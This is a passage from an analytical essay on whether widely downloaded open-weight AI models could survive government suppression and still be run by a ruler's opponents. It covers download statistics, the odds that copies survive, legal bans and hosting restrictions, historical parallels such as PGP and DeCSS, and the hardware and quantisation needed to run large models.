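Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. These figures are from the summer report, as reported in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese news article. Many of the smallest models cannot hold a conversation. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into numbers so that search software can compare them. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, according to The AI Wire's summary. Friedman calculates in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download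 Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that text-generation models accounted for only 17.6% of the downloads in his sample.

The pattern is weaker among language models alone, where those with fewer than 10 billion weights have about 75% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of downloaded models in 2025 was 20.8 billion weights, while the median was 406 million. A few users download very large models, which raises the mean, but the typical user downloads one small enough to run on a phone.

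The most copied models are also old. No model published in 2026 had reached the platform's top 25 by August, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. An opposition that had to rely on the most common models would be using software from before ChatGPT. Frontier-class releases attract thousands of likes in their first weeks, but only one model was in the top 25 for both likes and downloads.

A download also doesn't have to involve a person. Lambert and Brand define it as any request to the part of the site that hosts model files, including requests from scripts. For many models, Hugging Face counts requests for a small settings file, so a program that only checks this file adds one to the total without fetching any weights. Software companies run automatic tests many times a day, and each test may load a model again.

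Automated requests can distort download counts even for very large models. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in two versions, a raw one and one trained to follow instructions. Most people would want the second, yet the raw version has 20.6 million downloads and the other has 3.9 million. Researchers and companies that fine-tune models prefer raw versions, but they are unlikely to outnumber everyone else by five to one, so automated requests probably account for some of the difference.

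Other errors make the counts too low. A company can download a model once and install it on thousands of machines. Cloud providers store their own copies, so Hugging Face doesn't log their customers' use. The counts also exclude copies that people get from ModelScope, through BitTorrent or from a friend's hard drive.

Heavy use does not imply many copies either, because a handful of hosting companies can serve many people from a few copies. MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights from the Chinese company Xiaomi, came out in December 2025 and by January 2026 was producing 27.2% of the open-model text on OpenRouter. Lambert and Brand found no comparable rise in its downloads. Longpre and colleagues also distrust OpenRouter's figures because its customers are a limited group who favour models they cannot easily reach elsewhere. Text volume also exaggerates how many tasks people give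 to open models. These models led on OpenRouter in the amount of text processed but not in the number of requests, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

Finally, download counts don't fall when people delete their copies, because Hugging Face has no way of detecting deletions. Longpre and colleagues could also include only models that were still public when they collected their data. The copies of Llama that Hugging Face removed in March 2023 would therefore be missing from it, however many people had saved them.

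### How many copies of the largest models exist

The most useful number for assessing the reserve would be how many people and organisations hold a complete copy of a model such as R1 on a machine that no large cloud company controls. Neither Longpre and colleagues nor Lambert and Brand estimate this, and their data could not support an estimate.

The download count gives a rough upper limit on the copies that came directly from Hugging Face, but that limit is implausibly high. DeepSeek published R1 with most of its weights at 8 bits each, so a full copy takes up about 671 gigabytes. If all 24.8 million downloads had been complete and kept, they would fill more than 800,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. About 25,000 holders would have R1 if one download in a thousand left a full copy on an independent machine, and about 250 if one in a hundred thousand did. The published figures are compatible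 with both estimates, and a determined government might be able to find all 250 holders but not all 25,000.

Known holders of R1 include DeepSeek, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Amazon and the American search company Perplexity. Microsoft and Amazon added R1 to their clouds within about ten days of its release, and Perplexity published a retrained full-size version the next month. The summer report found that most of the American open models above 100 billion weights in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantised or otherwise converted versions of Chinese ones. The chip maker AMD had uploaded many of the conversions. Converting a model requires all of its weights, so the companies that made these versions also had full copies of the originals.

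So the largest Chinese models exist in full in at least two rival countries, held by several competing companies. This makes the first premise true in a limited sense, and for models of up to about 10 billion weights it is true beyond reasonable doubt. But every holder of R1 named here is a company with a public address and lawyers who would receive any legal demand. Private holders would be much harder to find, and they have little reason to announce themselves. Llama is a partial exception, because Meta makes people accept its conditions and give their details before they download from its official pages, so some of its holders are already on record.

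## Whether a government can confiscate or suppress the copies

Wide copying protects a ruler's opponents only if no government can confiscate or destroy all the copies, which is the second premise of the argument. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. The answer depends on which of four powers the government uses: seizing the copies, removing them from hosting platforms, punishing people who have or use them, or barring companies and cloud providers from running them. Even if a government failed to seize the copies, it could still put the largest models out of most people's reach by ordering a dozen companies not to run them.

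### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose n people each hold one copy of a model, and a government's searches destroy each copy with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is qⁿ. With 1,000 copies and a 99% chance of losing each one, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

The published download figures are compatible with R1 having 250 independent holders or 25,000. The difference matters only if the searches are extraordinarily thorough:

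| Chance of losing each copy | No survivors from 250 copies | From 1,000 copies | From 25,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Less than 1 in 100 billion | Effectively zero | Effectively zero |
| 99% | 8% | 0.004% | Effectively zero |
| 99.9% | 78% | 37% | About 1 in 70 billion |

In reality some copies are much easier to find than others. Suppose 240 of the 250 holders were companies that would certainly hand over their files, and the other ten each had an even chance of keeping theirs hidden. The probability of losing every copy would depend only on those ten, and would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. One surviving copy is enough to start again, because copies are exact. Sending the 671 gigabytes of R1 over a 100-megabit connection takes about 15 hours.

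All of this assumes that the losses are independent, which they seldom are. An arrested holder, for example, may name the friend who gave her the files. If a single event would destroy every copy with probability c, the chance that none survives becomes c + (1 − c)qⁿ. With c at 5%, and 1,000 copies that each have a 99% chance of being lost, that chance is 5.004%. Doubling the number of copies lowers it to 5.000%, while halving c lowers it to about 2.5%. Beyond the first thousand or so copies, spreading them across countries, kinds of owner and methods of storage therefore helps far more than making more of them.

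Several events could plausibly destroy most copies at once. A law that threatened prison might lead thousands of holders to delete their files in the same week, without any searches. A government could order Microsoft, Apple and Google to send out an update that found and erased weight files. Amazon did something similar on a small scale in July 2009, when it deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles because the publisher had no right to sell the book. Malware could erase weight files without the companies' help, but neither method would reach a drive that its owner keeps unplugged.

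Copies can also be lost because holders don't keep them. Some people expect to be able to download a model again, so they have no copy when the site closes. Others delete old models to make room for new ones, so the number of copies of any given model falls even if no government acts.

There is no good way to estimate c. It is probably small for all the copies in the world taken together, since one event would have to reach unplugged drives in several rival countries. It is much larger for the copies that people in one country could realistically obtain. If the newspaper editor loses her drive, a surviving copy at a university in Singapore helps her only if someone can get it to her.

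### Seizing copies

Weights are ordinary files, so a holder can rename them, encrypt them or store them among video files. All of R1 fits on a small portable drive. Police searching homes at random would have to search a great many to find one copy, and would have trouble recognising it if it were encrypted.

A government could use download records to look for copies. Hugging Face can tell users apart in its logs, as the counts by Longpre and colleagues show, and an internet provider can notice several hundred gigabytes going to a private home. Meta has request forms from people who asked for Llama. These records could lead to people who downloaded a model directly, but not to those who later copied it from a friend's drive.

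Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* reports that American officials acknowledge they cannot realistically remove or block models that people have already downloaded and run themselves. A government that could search any home at any time, without the warrants American police need, would raise q, though the arithmetic suggests that it would still have to find nearly every copy.

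### Removing copies from hosting platforms

Taking a model off a website is far easier than searching for drives that hold copies of it. In its 2024 report, the NTIA found that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access" to them, since people who have downloaded the files can share them by other means. The agency concluded that restrictions work best on models that developers have not yet widely released.

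The same report gives two reasons why removal would still hurt. Large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so legal demands have more effect on them. The NTIA also cites a comment from the software platform GitHub that most things posted online stay obscure unless a platform helps people find them. A model that survives on a few hundred drives would therefore be hard to get for someone who doesn't know any of the owners.

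People can build other channels. For more than a decade, Cubans with poor internet access have copied *el paquete semanal*, a weekly collection of about a terabyte of films, programmes and software, from one hard drive to another. R1 would fit in one week's package. But the Cuban government has largely tolerated the trade, and the couriers would be easier to stop if carrying the drives led to prison.

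For now, most people depend on Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy for $12.93 billion. The platform has more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models, according to Nvidia figures repeated in UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. Justice Department officials want to know whether owning the site would give Nvidia control over how AI models reach their users, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and says the platform will continue to support other companies' chips and clouds.

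The department is asking about competition, but someone worried about entrenchment would ask how easily a government could make the platform remove a model. Hugging Face is already an American company, so the government could send it a letter today like the one Anthropic received in June. Nvidia would have more to lose by refusing than Hugging Face does, because it needs the Commerce Department's permission for many of its foreign sales. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added licence requirements for certain advanced computing products going to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A president who wanted a model taken down could hold up those licences without issuing an order about the model.

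Nvidia also has a commercial reason to resist. Zhou (2026) points out in a newsletter article, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, that the company gains when open models spread, because the people who run them buy chips. The sale won't affect copies that people have already saved, but it matters to those who use the platform as their storage and to anyone who wants a model for the first time after a crackdown begins.

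### Punishing possession and use

Lawmakers have already proposed criminal laws that could cover possessing or downloading model weights. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 included an offence of possessing an AI model made or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse, with a sentence of up to five years. That offence covers a narrow class of models that almost nobody defends. In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley proposed in January 2025 to ban imports of AI technology from China. Congress did not pass his bill, which some commentators thought could make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

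An American law against possessing ordinary model weights would face a constitutional challenge, and lawyers disagree about whether it would succeed. The central question is whether the First Amendment protects weights as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights work mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of how courts might treat a licensing system, similarly concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

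An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expression and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for a law and draw it as narrowly as possible. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position that leaves room for most regulation but doesn't claim that weights lie wholly outside the amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections either way.

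A president who has already suspended the courts can ignore constitutional protection, but while judges still have authority, it lets universities, companies and hobbyists build up copies openly. It also affects what records exist. Just Security, another legal publication, warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their customers are, which would destroy open access. A later government could start its searches with the resulting customer lists.

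A ban can deter most people even if few are punished. Today the police can infer almost nothing about someone from a downloaded Qwen model, because millions of people have one. If ordinary users deleted theirs after a ban, the remaining copies would belong largely to criminals, enthusiasts and dissidents, and finding one would give the police a reason to investigate its owner. The editor could still keep her copy, but her risk would grow as more people deleted theirs.

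### Barring companies and clouds from running them

Open weights are easiest to suppress where somebody runs them as a business. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press), MacCarthy (2026) argues that the United States should test open models for dangers and ban those that fail. Despite the common objection that such a ban is unenforceable, he argues that it would work because users would need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and American law reaches all of these companies. He expects a ban to push the forbidden models underground, where ordinary businesses would not use them. He compares it with laws against guns, copyright infringement and images of child abuse, which governments enforce although some people break them.

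MacCarthy overstates how much users need these companies. People can share weights without a platform and run smaller models on their own machines. His examples also differ. A computer cannot copy a gun as it can a film, and copyright law has not made pirated films scarce. But he is right about most users, since a hospital or bank will not run software its lawyers have forbidden. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also argues that controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints.

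The case against a ban rests partly on how many versions of a model there are. Writing for the Atlantic Council, Schnapper-Casteras, who is also general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company that runs one on its own servers, to a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. He would rather the government enforce existing laws against fraud and trade secret theft, and decline to buy products it distrusts. His questions are difficult for a government that wants a fair and predictable rule, but a government that didn't mind being unfair could ban all the versions and prosecute whomever it liked.

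Derivatives can nevertheless be hard to identify in practice. The Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as the country's largest model, with some government funding. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files showed it was built on DeepSeek V3. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could rewrite those files. Investigators would then have to compare the weights, which takes more skill and may give a less certain answer if the model has been heavily retrained.

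By mid-October 2026 the United States had not banned Chinese open models, but officials and members of Congress had considered several measures:

| Measure | What it would restrict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Adding DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or others to the Entity List | What those companies can buy from American suppliers | No listing by mid-October |
| Executive order on hosting | American companies that host Chinese models, by making them liable | Under consideration in early September, according to press reports |
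| Bans on particular models | Models that officials consider a security risk | The White House's reported preference over a blanket ban |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal purchase and use of models from "foreign entities of concern" and of software built on them | Bill before the House since 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Defense Department purchase and use of many Chinese models and their derivatives | Proposal, not yet law |

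The Entity List is a blacklist of foreign organisations. Suppliers need a licence to sell American-controlled goods to a listed company, and officials normally refuse one, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Listing DeepSeek would therefore make it harder for the company to train another model, but would not by itself make anyone delete R1. By June, a panel of US agencies had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. In late July, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it seemed certain that some Chinese companies would be added to the list, but according to Zhou, none of the open-weight developers had been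 added by 15 October.

The order on hosting, described in a Lawfare article of 3 September, would affect the reserve most. It would require no searches, and most Americans who use the largest Chinese models would lose access to them once a few cloud companies complied. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that the White House prefers narrower bans. According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying privately for restrictions on Chinese models, although OpenAI had signed the industry letter against restricting open weights. Both companies lose customers to cheaper Chinese models.

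The two congressional proposals concern only the government's own purchases and use. But Zhou argues that they would also affect private companies, because a firm that sells to federal agencies may avoid Chinese models rather than keep two versions of its product. Section 1651 defines derivatives broadly enough to include models fine-tuned, quantised, merged or distilled from a restricted one. The FIREWALL Act has exceptions for law enforcement and national security, so the police could still use models that other agencies had to remove.

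In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced export controls on the weights of advanced AI models but exempted published weights, as *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts. The department later said it would not enforce the controls, and rescinded them in November 2026.

Even a clear ban can fail if officials don't enforce it. In the blog post *Banning What Beats Us*, polispandit recalls that the American ban on the Chinese video app TikTok worked for one weekend in January 2025, while app stores complied, and then went unenforced for a year after the president suspended it. The episode is reassuring for cases where a president doesn't want to enforce a ban. But it also shows that app stores can withdraw a very popular product over a weekend when the government wants them to, and someone trying to entrench their power would need that kind of compliance.

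### What happened to PGP and DeCSS

Two programs from the 1990s suggest how long copied software can outlast attempts to suppress it, and what it loses along the way.

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") for free in 1991, and copies quickly spread abroad. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the government was much less willing to stop the export of books than of software. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. The government loosened its export rules in 1996 and again in 2000.

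PGP therefore survived and became legal to export. But Americans had always been free to use it within the United States, and banks and software companies wanted strong encryption for their own products, so the government was fighting a powerful industry, and only over exports. Few ordinary people ever used PGP, and billions instead got encryption through web browsers and messaging apps, whose makers could include it openly.

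DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs, appeared in October 1999. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, helped write it. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* for publishing the program and won. In 2001 an American appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but held that the law could still restrict it because of what it does when run. By then, protesters had printed the code on T-shirts and turned it into a poem. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003, and programs that do the same job remain easy to find.

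The film studios never got rid of the code, but they kept lawful businesses from using it in the products that most people buy. In 2004 American courts stopped 321 Studios from selling its DVD-copying software, and the company closed that year. Several versions of Linux still leave out the component that unlocks DVDs, so users have to find and install it themselves.

An American ban on a widely copied model would probably end much the same way, with the files easy enough for determined people to find but no reputable company offering them. Dissidents could manage without the model being legal and widely used, since they already break the rules of the government they oppose. But they would lose the commercial hosts, the steady repairs to the software that runs the model, and the crowd of ordinary users they could hide among.

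Weights are also harder to keep in use than either program. DeCSS was short enough to print on a shirt and ran on any home computer. R1 would fill more than 200 million pages at 3,000 characters a page, and it needs expensive machines to run, so a government could look for the machines as well as the files.

### A ban in one country and a ban that major powers share

When one country bans a model, foreign hosts can still offer it, exiles can run it and smugglers can bring it back in. North Korea punishes people who watch or distribute South Korean television with years in labour camps and sometimes death, but films and programmes kept arriving on memory sticks, many of them across the border with China. Smuggling fell sharply after 2020, when both countries tightened the border during the pandemic. North Korea also made its penalties harsher that year, but its earlier penalties had never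 reduced smuggling as much.

Other governments have reasons not to join an American ban on Chinese models. Besides Rakuten's model, Homeland Security News Wire lists another that Japan's government funded and Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion, both built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan and Singapore would have to abandon their own projects to join the ban. American closed models have not looked like a safe replacement since the June order. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* quotes French president Emmanuel Macron, who warned in June of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight.

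The survival formula can distinguish separate bans from a joint one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three blocs of countries and each has a 30% chance of suppressing every usable copy on its territory. If they act independently, the chance that all three succeed is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Adding a 10% chance that they agree on a joint ban that works everywhere raises the total chance of suppression to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027, or about 12%. Most of the risk in this example comes from the joint ban, even though it is fairly unlikely.

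MacCarthy wants that kind of agreement for safety reasons. He recognises that American law cannot easily reach companies and customers abroad, and proposes that the United States and China cooperate against dangerous models as they already do against child abuse networks and online fraud. He would require any model sold in the United States to pass American safety tests, which would give China a reason to negotiate.

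The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed only on general language. On 23 July 2026 all 21 members of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies that includes both countries, endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). If members agree on a definition of that phrase, it could later become a shared list of models that platforms may host. Both governments were considering their own restrictions that same week, and China has since drafted export controls that would cover some of its most advanced models. But the US wants to limit Chinese models in America, while China wants to limit what leaves the country, so their measures could overlap without either government trying to destroy copies that people already have.

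Rivalry between the major powers also protects the reserve. If an American president were making his rule permanent, China would have little reason to help him take copies away from his opponents and might gladly supply them with more. The same holds in reverse. This protection would fail if the major powers came to fear their own citizens' use of AI more than one another. They could then agree to ban private copies while letting their armies and police keep theirs. Several governments would still have the weights and could check one another, but each government's domestic opponents would have almost no copies.

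## The hardware needed to run a copy

The third premise of the argument is that holders can run their copies without the entrencher's permission. Someone who has kept R1 on a hidden drive still needs a machine that can hold the whole model in memory, and a fast one can cost as much as a house. Smaller models run on an ordinary gaming computer, which would not attract official attention. Whether the premise is true depends on which model the holder needs and how much work she wants it to do.

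### How much memory a model takes

The space for the weights follows from a short formula:

memory in bytes ≈ number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

DeepSeek V3's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, or 336 at 4 bits. A standard AI server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory (141 per chip), enough for the 8-bit version. Eight of the older H100s have 640 gigabytes, which is too little. Solaiman and colleagues give V3's size as about 1.3 terabytes, which matches the 16-bit version and would not fit on the eight H200s they recommend.

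The machine also needs working memory. Most of this holds the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text so far. Without it, the model would have to recompute them for every new word. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once. Solaiman and colleagues suggest allowing about 20% more memory than the weights take up, though long texts can need more. For Llama 3.1 405B, they calculate a cache of 123 gigabytes at the model's maximum text length.

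| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Hardware that holds the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB | One gaming card with 32 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB | Four H100s |
| DeepSeek V3 or R1 | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB | One server with eight H100s |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Two servers with eight H200s each |

The Qwen model's weights take up half of the gaming card's memory at 4 bits, but at 8 bits they would fill it and leave no working memory. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500 in 2025. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that an H200 cost about $32,000 early that year, so the eight needed to run V3 at 8 bits cost about $256,000, not counting the rest of the server.

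The last model in the table, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is one of the strongest open models of late 2026. Moonshot AI published its weights on 5 November, and its Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights. It ranked first among open models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' tasks, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The article also warns that "downloadable" is a long way from "runnable at home". At the H200 price above, the sixteen chips would cost about $512,000.

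Some strong models are smaller. DeepSeek (2026) says V4.1-Flash, released in September, has 552 billion weights, or 276 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and that its cache needs a quarter of the chip memory that the previous generation's did. IT之家 reports that V4.1-Flash scored 92.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 94.2% for K3.1 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long jobs at a computer's command line, the scores were 42.3% and 65.7%. K3.1 Pro needs roughly five times the memory, and the improvement is mainly in carrying out work unaided rather than in answering exam questions.

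### Why a mixture-of-experts model needs room for all its weights

K3.1 Pro, like V3 and R1, is a mixture-of-experts model, so the weights it uses change from one token, or fragment of text, to the next. Moonshot built it on K3, in which nearly every layer contains 896 small sub-networks called experts, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. For each token, a component called a router scores the experts and sends the token to 16 of them, along with two that handle every token. The next token may go to a different 16. Over a page of text, the model is likely to use most of its experts, and nobody knows in advance which ones, so the machine has to keep all of them available.

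A model's weights don't all have to be on the expensive chips. CNews' *Nodul запустила DeepSeek V4.1 Flash на 2 видеокартах вместо 8* (2026) reports that, in an experiment, the Russian company Nodul ran V4.1-Flash on two H200s instead of the usual eight. The weights were slightly too large for the two chips, so Nodul kept the most frequently used experts on the chips and moved the others to the server's ordinary memory. With twenty sessions running at once, this and other changes raised the speed from 5.4 to 36.4 tokens a second per session.

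Much of the gain came from measuring which experts the users' own work activated. By the company's own measurements, a layout based on public statistics reached 17.3 tokens a second, and one based on programming sessions reached 28.1. The server belonged to Selectel, a Russian hosting firm, so the Russian government could easily have had the experiment shut down.

A user who can accept slow output doesn't need AI chips. In January 2025 Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at Hugging Face, published a parts list for a machine costing about $6,000 that ran R1 at 8 bits from ordinary memory, at 6 to 8 tokens a second. Such a machine is slow mainly because it has to read every weight in use from memory for each token, which for R1 means 37 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its weights for every token, so at 8 bits it would take about eleven times as long. R1's mixture-of-experts design requires more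 memory to hold the model, but it uses only some of the weights for each token, which makes cheap, slow memory tolerable. Carrigan's machine would still take about 24 minutes to generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer.

### What quantisation costs

The 4-bit column of the table is useful only if a 4-bit model is nearly as good as the original. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this on R1 and V3 in *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*. They ran quantised versions through nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, and compared the average scores with those of the 8-bit originals. The V3 results below are for its March 2025 update.

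| Version | File size | Loss for R1 | Loss for V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 377 GB | 0.68% | 1.35% |
| 3-bit, standard method | 298 GB | 1.80% | 1.85% |
| 3-bit, the study's own method | 281 GB | 0.34% | 0.30% |
| 2-bit, standard method | 228 GB | Not tested | 14.66% |
| 2-bit, selective method | 212 GB | 0.94% | Not tested |

The files are larger than the formula predicts because these formats keep some weights at higher precision; the smallest "2-bit" file averages 2.7 bits a weight. Differences of a percent or so mean little, since scores on the hardest mathematics test varied by several points between runs. The 14.66% loss is real and fell heavily on difficult reasoning. V3's score on that mathematics test dropped from 57.9 to 31.3, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped only from 89.1 to 85.6.

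Other studies find a sharp decline near 2 bits. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that Mixtral 8x7B averaged 72.7% at 16 bits and 70.9% at 3 bits, but 58.7% when every expert had 2 bits. Giving the more sensitive experts extra bits raised the 2-bit average to 62.6% in the same 13.1 gigabytes. *GEMQ* (2026) reports that a small DeepSeek model's score fell from 64.2% to 50.1% with uniform 2-bit experts, and to 53.8% with a better allocation of bits. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Adaptive Mixture-of-Experts via Low-Rank Compensation* (2025), Mixtral's average fell from 70% to 34% with a cruder technique.

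Quantising to 4 bits barely lowers scores on these tests. Going much further is risky, and the result depends on who made the file, which for most holders would be one of the volunteers who repackage models. The tests also consist mainly of exam questions and short programs, and small errors might accumulate over a task that takes hours.

Quantisation doesn't make the largest models small enough for a home computer either. Zhao and colleagues put the total memory for the smallest R1 file at 398 gigabytes, including room for a long text, which is more than twelve RTX 5090s have between them. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, so the model already has most of the memory saving and 1,400 gigabytes is close to its normal size.

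### How long frontier performance takes to reach a gaming card

Models small enough to run on one graphics card keep improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that a single RTX 5090 could run models as capable as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. This is still its latest estimate for consumer hardware.

The estimated delay between leading closed models and small open ones is a range because it depends on the test. Qwen3-32B, released in April 2025, scored 66.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading closed model, had scored 60% six months earlier. On LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Qwen3-32B only matched the version of GPT-4o released in May 2024, almost a year earlier. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for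 particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer.

The estimate is also more than a year old, and it predates the long, unsupervised tasks on which K3.1 Pro does much better than smaller models. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), a talk by a specialist in running models locally, forecasts that a model running on an RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 already trailed the best closed models, so on this forecast a gaming card would be more than 18 months behind the frontier. This is one practitioner's guess, but it is probably closer than the older estimate to what an opposition should expect for demanding work.

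### Ten copies against 12,500

A ruler's opponents might own good hardware but far too little of it. Suppose an opposition movement has 80 H200s and the state has 100,000. If each copy of a model needs eight chips, the opposition can run 10 copies and the state 12,500. K3.1 Pro needs sixteen chips per copy, so the opposition could run 5 copies of it and the state 6,250.

More efficient software doesn't change the ratio, because both sides can use it. If everyone adopted Nodul's arrangement of two chips a copy, the opposition would have 40 copies and the state 50,000, still 1,250 times as many. But the opposition would have more copies than before, and at twenty sessions a copy it could serve 800 people at once, which is plenty for a newspaper and perhaps for a political party.

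The ratio of copies matters most in a race. Suppose both sides are looking for a flaw in the same software, and each copy makes one attempt a day with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The state's 12,500 copies have a 71% chance of finding the flaw on the first day, while the opposition's ten would need 1,000 days on average. These numbers are invented, but any contest that rewards many parallel attempts will look something like this. The ratio doesn't matter for translating a leaked report, because one copy is enough.

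For a large state, 100,000 chips is a modest number. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts shipments of just one family of AI chips, Broadcom-made TPUs, at the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. It also finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year. An opposition that can no longer buy hardware would fall further behind every quarter, even if the police found none of its machines.

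Foreign sanctions would not necessarily remove the Chinese government's hardware advantage, because it could keep running such models on Huawei's Ascend chips if American suppliers cut it off. By December 2026 those chips were already running V4.1-Flash for large numbers of users, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*, a Taiwanese news report.

### Why a government can seize hardware

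If police seize a drive that holds R1, anyone with another copy can duplicate it in an afternoon. An opposition group that loses eight H200s will find them harder to replace, because only a few companies can make such chips, and they sell mostly to large customers whose names and addresses they know.

The machines are also hard to hide while they run. A server with eight H200s draws around 10 kilowatts, as much as eight average American homes, and turns nearly all of it into heat. The opposition with 80 chips would need about 100 kilowatts before cooling, and its electricity company would notice. In May 2021, police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit that they suspected was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected its heat. They found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin on stolen electricity. A government could search for AI servers in the same way, or cut the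 power to a data centre.

Controls on buying chips are widely evaded, however. Epoch found trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. But those buyers only had to evade the American government, and they could run the servers in ordinary data centres. A dissident group has to get its chips across the border and then hide them from the police for as long as it uses them.

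Exiles could keep the hardware in a friendly country, run a large model there, and let people at home send it questions. A copy of R1 is 671 gigabytes, but a question and its answer take up a few kilobytes and can pass through a slow or disguised connection. This arrangement requires a host government that tolerates it and some link across the border. If a country had cut itself off from the internet, people there would need a machine of their own.

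### What small, scattered machines can do

Gaming computers are much safer to own than AI servers. An RTX 5090 draws about as much power as a small electric heater, and its owner has an innocent reason to have it. A ruler could stop new sales, but confiscating the cards in people's homes would mean taking computers from gamers, architects and film editors, most of whom had caused no trouble. Phones are safer still, but the models that fit on them can only do narrow jobs, such as the cassava diagnosis Mozilla describes.

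In principle, machines in different places can together run a model too large for any one of them. Each machine holds a few of the model's layers, runs them and passes the result to the next. The volunteer project Petals ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, this way in 2022, at about one token a second. The messages between machines are small. For K3, each token would take about 14 kilobytes (7,168 numbers at 16 bits each).

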